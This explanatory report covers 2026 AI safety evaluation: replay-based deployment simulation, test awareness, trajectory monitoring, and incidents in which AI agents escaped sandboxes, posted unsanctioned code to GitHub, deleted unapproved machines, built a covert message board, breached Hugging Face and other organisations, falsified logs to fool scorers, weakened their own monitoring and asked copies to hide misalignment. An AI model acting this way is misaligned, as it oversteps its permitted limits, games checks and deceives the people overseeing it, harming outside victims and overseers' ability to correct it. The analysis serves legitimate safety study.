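F and S use the same model and the same simulated environment but different conversations, so F / S measures the effect of changes in use. S and R use conversations from the same deployment, so S / R measures the environment error. The effect of changes in use and the environment error can also partly cancel each other out.

The environment caused most of the error in the categories with the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. A fault that depends on a browser tool's behavior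 is plausibly sensitive to such differences.

An environment error is probably easier to correct than a change in what people ask. A developer can also look for it early by simulating the current model and comparing the result with its real traffic. This comparison might not reveal an error that affects only the next model's behavior.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, because the prompts come from people who were using the product. Williams and colleagues tested this by giving a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whole trajectories (the full sequence of messages and actions on a task) and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from simulated traffic.

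The copy mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real traffic were in conversations where users were trying out the model or doing school assignments.

Asking the model directly measures what it can recognise, not what it thinks about unprompted. Another monitor therefore searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone might oversee or score its behaviour. It found metagaming in 62% of trajectories from tests for scheming, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

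The simulated trajectories in OpenAI's comparison continued GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the comparison did not test the usual case, in which a candidate model continues conversations that an older model wrote. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like other models judged it to be. Regenerating the last reply, or even the last nine messages, did not remove the effect. The clearest differences were between companies, and every model tested judged conversations by Anthropic's Claude to look more like real use. OpenAI may largely avoid this problem when it replays its own models' conversations, but an auditor who replays them with another company's model may not.

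Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using public conversations as the real use. They report the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Recognition seems widespread and growing, though less complete than OpenAI's figure of nearly 100% suggests. The difference may come from the choice of tests and conversations.

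Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented tests more realistic in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. They had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the scenario and choose the most realistic version. They then showed a copy of the tested model an invented conversation next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. GPT-5.5 picked the invented one 6% of the time, up from 1% without the technique, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 picked it 26% of the time, up from 10%. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the invented one 50% of the time.

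The results also suggest that a scenario's realism affects how models behave. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was explicit, but more often went along when the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually. GPT-5.5, by contrast, showed less concerning behaviour in the realistic scenarios. An unrealistic test can apparently make a model look better or worse than it would be in use.

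If a model rarely says it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that in all six models studied, researchers could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)*, a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead if they do not specify which kind of awareness was measured. OpenAI's use of several measures helps here, and the close match on each supports the claim that replay looks like ordinary use. But these results are averages over ordinary conversations, and the few in which a dangerous action is possible may look more like tests.

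### Simulating tools for agents

Replay is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. One trajectory can include hundreds of tool calls. Developers can't safely connect the unreleased model to live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets during the evaluation.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this by using GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who had used GPT-5.4 for coding. They gave the second model the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

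To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to identify the real one. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also similar to those in real use.

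This is strong evidence that the simulation can resemble real coding work. It is weaker evidence for cases where the candidate takes a very different path from the original trajectory, because that trajectory then helps the simulator less. Williams and colleagues also do not report how their GPT-5.5 coding forecasts compared with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, which would be the harder test.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5 includes rates from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and cautions that traffic and processing change over time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

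### A public version for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. Its creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three recent models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified which of two models had the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

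Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between misalignment rates in replayed WildChat conversations and rates in real use. Replaying WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real-world rate, even though none of the original conversations could have contained that model's quirks. A useful replay therefore doesn't always need recent conversations.

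The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled long tasks that use tools. Public data can give an outsider a rough idea of how a chatbot behaves, but it is a poor basis for judging a coding agent.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, their ranking almost matched Petri's (a rank correlation of 0.97). They offer two explanations: ordinary faults may predict more serious ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly measure ordinary faults too. If the second is right, the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. Bias is also an obvious concern because an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's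 competitors, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, gave almost the same ranking.

An auditor can instead collect its own records. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)*, using its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code as examples of real use. Such records are recent and include tools, but they come from one unusual group of users.

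### What replay cannot forecast

Replay does not solve the problem of rare failures. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095.

This is the same limit that the 3/n bound sets on any test run without failures. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in which failure is more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. Until that works, stress tests are still needed to find rare failures.

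Replaying past conversations, however many, may not reveal how a candidate model would use or misuse a new ability, because users of the older model had no reason to ask for something it could not do. The way people use a model can also change after a product update or a major news event. OpenAI's results cover a series of fairly similar models, and Williams and colleagues caution that these results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

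Some failures also develop over a long exchange. For emotional reliance, where a model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, OpenAI forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and observed 32.1. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 12.6, so the simulation forecast a slight fall, but the rate more than doubled. The paper gives no separate explanation for this error, and replaying a single reply may not be the cause. Still, an error in this category is worrying after the sycophantic update of 2025. Replay would have been well suited to detecting that update's open flattery, which was common enough to appear in a small sample, if a grader or auditor had been looking for it.

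Another limit is that the graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's reasoning. To decide whether a model fabricated a fact, for instance, the grader looks in the reasoning for signs that the model knew the claim was untrue. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning increased the average error on WildChat only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

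This dependence has become more serious with GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. Tomek Korbak, one of the developers of Deployment Simulation, told the AI publication Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the trend. Astra also voiced more awareness of being tested than Sol did, and OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that such awareness limits its alignment results. Serious flags halved in the coding simulation, which may well reflect better behaviour. But if the graders relied on the reasoning there too, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour was harder to see in it.

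Deployment Simulation also cannot replace monitoring, because it depends on monitoring both to make a forecast and to check it. The prefixes come from the logs of an earlier deployment, so a company launching its first product has none of its own, and the developer of a model with published weights may have none either. After release, only measurements of real traffic can show whether the forecast was right. Without them, OpenAI would have had no reason to doubt its forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking.

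## A long-running OpenAI model withdrawn from internal use

Deployment Simulation mostly tests a model's next reply, but some failures take much longer to develop. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model that was only in internal deployment, meaning that staff used it for real work inside the company, partly because of something that took the model an hour to do. OpenAI had built the model to work alone on one problem for very long periods, and had announced in May that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

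*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reports that limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account.

### The unsanctioned post on GitHub

OpenAI's main example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI was using the contest as an internal evaluation, and the long-running model found a significant improvement to the training method. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results through a GitHub pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code.

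The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block access to outside systems. It spent an hour searching for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its result to the public project.

The model could have chosen GitHub by mistake, because it had two conflicting sets of instructions. It is harder to explain that way why the model spent an hour getting past the sandbox, since a blocked connection is a fairly clear sign that it did not have permission.

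OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. The leak did little harm and even helped the other participants, but OpenAI could not take the result back. If the model had posted a password or a customer's data, closing the request would not have undone that leak either.

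In other incidents, the model got around security checks in order to finish a task.

### What an earlier test could have found

According to OpenAI, previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them. Evaluations designed for those models could therefore miss what a more persistent model would do, including failures that take longer to appear than the test lasts.

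Persistence can make a model more dangerous even if it is no better at hacking. Suppose that each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A model that gives up after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time. A model that makes 100 attempts gets through

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model can learn from each failure, and a barrier with no weakness would withstand all of them. Still, the example suggests that a better release evaluation would have had to run for hours, block something the model needed for its task, and count the attempts to get past the block as well as the successes.

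The behavior of earlier models might have been a warning. OpenAI writes that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up on the pull request. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, argues that if a model is looking for a way out of its sandbox, something has already gone badly wrong, whether or not it finds one. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the earlier models searched. If they did, their attempts were near misses that OpenAI could have learned from before it built a model that kept trying.

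OpenAI says limited, monitored use revealed the problems. It does not say when internal use began or whether an automated monitor, an employee or someone in the contest first noticed the GitHub post, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

### Why checks on single actions miss harmful sequences

Many safety controls for AI assistants examine one action at a time. They block forbidden actions, ask the user to approve sensitive ones, and allow the rest. This works poorly when the harm depends on how an action relates to earlier ones.

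OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an example from the company's internal use of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When it could not find them where it looked, it substituted three others without approval, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. A check based only on the user's approval to delete three machines could have missed this. A monitor has to compare the machines affected with the ones the user named earlier.

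A developer could make the check on each action stricter, but false alarms add up over a long session. If a session has 1,000 actions and the check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 63% of sessions (1 − 0.999^1000) will have at least one false alarm. People interrupted that often may start to approve everything.

OpenAI responded with trajectory monitoring, in which a monitor reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user has set. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The pause is important because nobody is likely to be watching a model that works for days.

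The user knows best what the model was supposed to do, so it makes sense to give them this decision. But the user also wants the task finished and may know little about security, so they could easily approve an action that helps the task and endangers someone else's system.

A monitor's performance also depends on what it can see. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that monitors able to read a model's reasoning perform substantially better than monitors that see only its actions. This would change if models learned to shape their reasoning to mislead a monitor, so OpenAI tests whether they can follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 1.3% of the time, but that was about three times GPT-5.5's rate of 0.4%.

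### How OpenAI repaired the system

OpenAI started with incident-derived evaluations, tests built from past failures. They can be more realistic than invented tests because they can reproduce the length and circumstances of real work. OpenAI says that when it improved the model's results on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in use, but it gives no figures.

Such tests cover only known kinds of failure, and a model may still recognise them as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not give accurate failure rates.

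OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it next trained the model to remember them. OpenAI says this kept the model aligned for longer. thezvi doubts that forgetting was the main problem and thinks the model put its goal above its instructions. The GitHub case mostly supports this view. The model may have forgotten that it should post only to Slack, but it almost certainly knew about the sandbox, because it was searching for a way out of it.

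OpenAI then added the trajectory monitor and gave users better ways to inspect long sessions, see the model's actions and follow the monitor's interventions. These tools make the monitor more useful because users need to see easily what the model did to make an informed decision about resuming a paused session.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had observed no serious circumvention since.

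### How strong the evidence is

The replay is a sensible test, but the published results are too vague to show how reliable the safeguards are. "Considerably more" could mean that the share of misaligned actions caught rose from 20% to 50%, or from 50% to 95%. OpenAI also does not say how many replays it ran. If it ran 30 and none contained a serious miss, the 3/n upper bound on the rate of serious misses in similar runs would still be 10%.

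OpenAI acknowledges that it could not reproduce each failure exactly, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. In some replays the model may never have tried the original misaligned action, in which case the replay could not show whether the monitor would have caught it.

OpenAI replayed failures it already knew about, and does not say whether it set any aside while designing the monitor. As thezvi points out, its account also does not explain how the new system will catch kinds of behaviour that OpenAI has not anticipated.

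OpenAI does not explain why it rated the missed incidents as low severity, and two of them were near misses. In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. In the other, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before taking effect. If OpenAI rated these incidents as minor because the attempts failed, it may have underestimated what they reveal about the model. It may instead have judged that even successful attempts would have done little damage.

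The safeguards have also changed since the replay. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It intends to do this without weakening the safeguards, but reducing false alarms often increases misses, and OpenAI has not published the rate of either.

### Monitoring OpenAI's coding agents

The GPT-5.6 system card, published on 9 July, describes how OpenAI monitors its employees' use of coding agents. An automated monitor rates the severity of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Level 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor has assigned it only in artificial tests.

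OpenAI replayed internal coding work with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that Sol took level 3 actions more often. It saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use. This agreement supports the simulation, although Sol mistook the simulated work for real work 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly caused the increase, as it did with the withdrawn model. It described the absolute rates as low, released Sol and advised users to supervise its coding work, particularly on long tasks.

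In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's later account, notes that the monitors were off in the evaluations where the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face began.

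The August system works in stages, from classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

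If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a model can continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The withdrawn model needed an hour to escape its sandbox, so a response that slow might have come too late. The system has sometimes been much faster. In September, it flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the live internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

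By October OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Diario TI reports that the system also sends the next stage of review a random 5% of the traffic that the first classifiers do not flag. This should help OpenAI estimate how much those classifiers miss, which replaying known failures cannot do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

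An agent may also interfere with the monitor. In October, OpenAI said some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The argument about iterative deployment

OpenAI cites the withdrawn model in support of iterative deployment, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first, learns from its failures and then expands access. Sheahan (2026) likewise argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that testing before real use cannot reveal every failure.

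If a failure occurs once in 1,000 sessions, a trial of about 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of revealing it. If staff notice the first occurrence and pause the model immediately, the failure happens only once. If OpenAI had instead skipped the trial and run a million sessions without noticing the failure, it would have happened about 1,000 times. Limited use can prevent a lot of harm, but someone still has to experience the first failure.

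That person may not have agreed to the risk. The GitHub post went to a contest run by outsiders, and an employee may have lost work on one of the deleted machines. Internal use isn't necessarily low-risk, because a company's agents may have access to its code, passwords and other employees' machines. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

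A developer cannot rely on learning from a first failure that would be irreversible and catastrophic, such as the release of a pathogen. Limited use can still help if another barrier stops most dangerous attempts before they do damage, because the developer can then learn from those attempts. But the developer needs good reason to trust that barrier before the trial starts, and the withdrawn model got through its sandbox in an hour. For such dangers, a strong evaluation has to come before internal use as well as public release.

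OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. It also says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access.

Even where failures are reversible, iterative deployment works only if the developer corrects their causes. thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the incidents, but argues that it mainly improved its ability to catch misaligned actions and did not fix the model's tendency to attempt them. If a developer keeps patching individual problems, a more capable model may eventually find a gap that the monitors miss. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer of protection. For the withdrawn model, though, it reported only in general terms how many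 more actions the safeguards caught, and did not say how much less often the model attempted them.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring the internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer problems, because those models may have learned to evade detection. It said that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

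## Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and how each was found

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the withdrawn model, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and stopped it a week earlier, but did not know whose agents they were. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations, also during cybersecurity tests.

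These models caused the harm during testing, before any release evaluation could be completed, so refusing to release them would not have prevented it. The developers depended on containment, monitoring and people willing to stop a test. The victim of OpenAI's breach knew about it before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old logs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and relied instead on a sandbox with no direct internet access, according to its technical report on the incident (2026).

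METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

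Many of the tasks probably had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that an internal service for installing software packages also let them leave notes for one another and, through a flaw, reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these notes, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

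About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied private data and code. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the other agents.

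In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded instead that they did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the "flags", the pieces of data that count as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

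OpenAI had never turned that check on, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone. METR's explanation seems better supported, because it draws on the agents' reasoning and messages. It also affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Its models had been leaving notes in the package service since 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

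On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control. The staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

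Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more important. The monitor worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and people correctly identified the source, but they let the evaluation continue. In July they fixed the hole the agents had used, then restarted the tests that had led the agents to look for one.

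The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Activity that resembles hacking is normal in a hacking test, and staff who stopped every suspicious run would get few results. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. But agents had crossed the test's boundary, which is different from hacking a target inside it. Each crossing was a near miss that the company could have treated as a reason to stop.

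OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the system reads the agents' reasoning and they often wrote openly about cheating. But an earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June. The new rule that the most severe alerts lead to a pause by default is therefore at least as important as the new monitor.

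### How two companies discovered the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security signals. The agents first extracted confidential information from its production systems early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, so detection took about two days at most. The company has since changed its system so that a serious signal alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

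Hugging Face's intervention may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity then fell sharply. But the remaining agents were still copying source code on 13 July, so cutting off their access probably prevented some harm.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards against misuse slowed the review because they could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and did in hours what it says would usually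 take days.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an OpenAI monitor raised an alarm about activity inside the company's own systems, which agents were by then also attacking. Staff began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later, and during that time the agents gained much more control over OpenAI's research infrastructure.

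On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this exchange is when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

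OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the production breach nine days after the breach began and twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. It would probably have found the stolen credentials even without Hugging Face's public notice, because the alarm on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. But the agents had left Hugging Face by then, so OpenAI's monitoring did not shorten that attack.

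The agents also used exposed credentials or weaknesses to enter accounts on services other than Hugging Face, including a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. They reached that application on 9 July, which may be why Forlini dates the start of the attack to that day rather than to 11 July.

### How far outsiders could check OpenAI's account

METR's investigation is unusually detailed, but it does not cover the decisions that allowed the tests to continue. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) points out that the investigators concentrated on the last week. They did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the company responded or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own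 report is the only public account of what staff knew on 27 June.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR also acknowledges that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this concern affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but that it stands by its conclusions.

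Most transcripts were too long for people to read, many running to millions of tokens, so METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and had itself taken part in the attack. METR found no case in which Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. If Sol tends to excuse conduct that it also engages in, its analysis may have missed some of the agents' misconduct.

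In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified entries to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the false entries seemed intended to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler changes. A developer that relies on logs for its reviews therefore needs to keep a copy that the agents cannot alter.

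### Anthropic's search of its old logs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its models might have reached the internet. It had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

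The earliest incidents happened in April. PBS reports that the models had been playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which they break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. A misconfiguration in the outside test environment let them reach real systems, and they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that customers' versions have. Two of the three organisations said they had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

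Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected ones, or about 1 in 23,500. If a reviewer had drawn 1,000 of these runs at random, the chance of including even one affected run would have been

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 4%.

A search of every run for signs of internet access found the breaches within a day. Reading a small sample of runs would almost certainly have missed them.

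Anthropic took about three months to start looking and then found all three incidents in one day, which makes the delay harder to defend. If it had run the same search every week, it could have caught the April breach within about eight days and perhaps prevented the later ones. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair inference, particularly as two of the victims had noticed nothing either. Checking whether a supposedly isolated model has reached the internet is a fairly obvious step in any such test, though Anthropic might say it did not know what to search for until OpenAI's disclosure.

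The letter also quotes Anthropic's account of the model Claude Mythos 5. The model correctly recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because Mythos 5 treated the real world as a test in which attacks were allowed. Training a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test would address both problems, but this is difficult in a hacking exercise because the model is supposed to attack something.

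Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution. Such a task recreates the temptation that both companies' agents faced, and a developer could have included one before the breaches. The release evaluation was weaker than it needed to be, but even a better one would have come too late to prevent harm done by a model still in testing.

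Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported the actions on 4 August. It had given the model internet access on purpose, so the model failed to respect limits but did not escape.

### Comparing the delays

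In another breach, an AI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The developer learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

The table puts the cases side by side. The Hugging Face breach has two rows because the victim and the developer discovered it separately.

| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Finder |
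|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, found by the victim | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring |
| Hugging Face breach, traced by the developer | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI staff, after an alarm on 19 July and contact with Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents' earlier use of exposed Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Unknown | By 26 August | Apparently OpenAI's investigation of the July breach |
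| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's review of old logs |
| Mythos 5 in a UK AISI test | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | Reported by AISI; method unknown |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told 10 September; public date unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face had the shortest delay in detection. It was defending a live service, so any unauthorized access to its production systems was a reason for alarm. The developers had a harder task because they expected their agents to behave like attackers, but they had much better information. They knew which machines the agents were allowed to reach, and they had the agents' full records.

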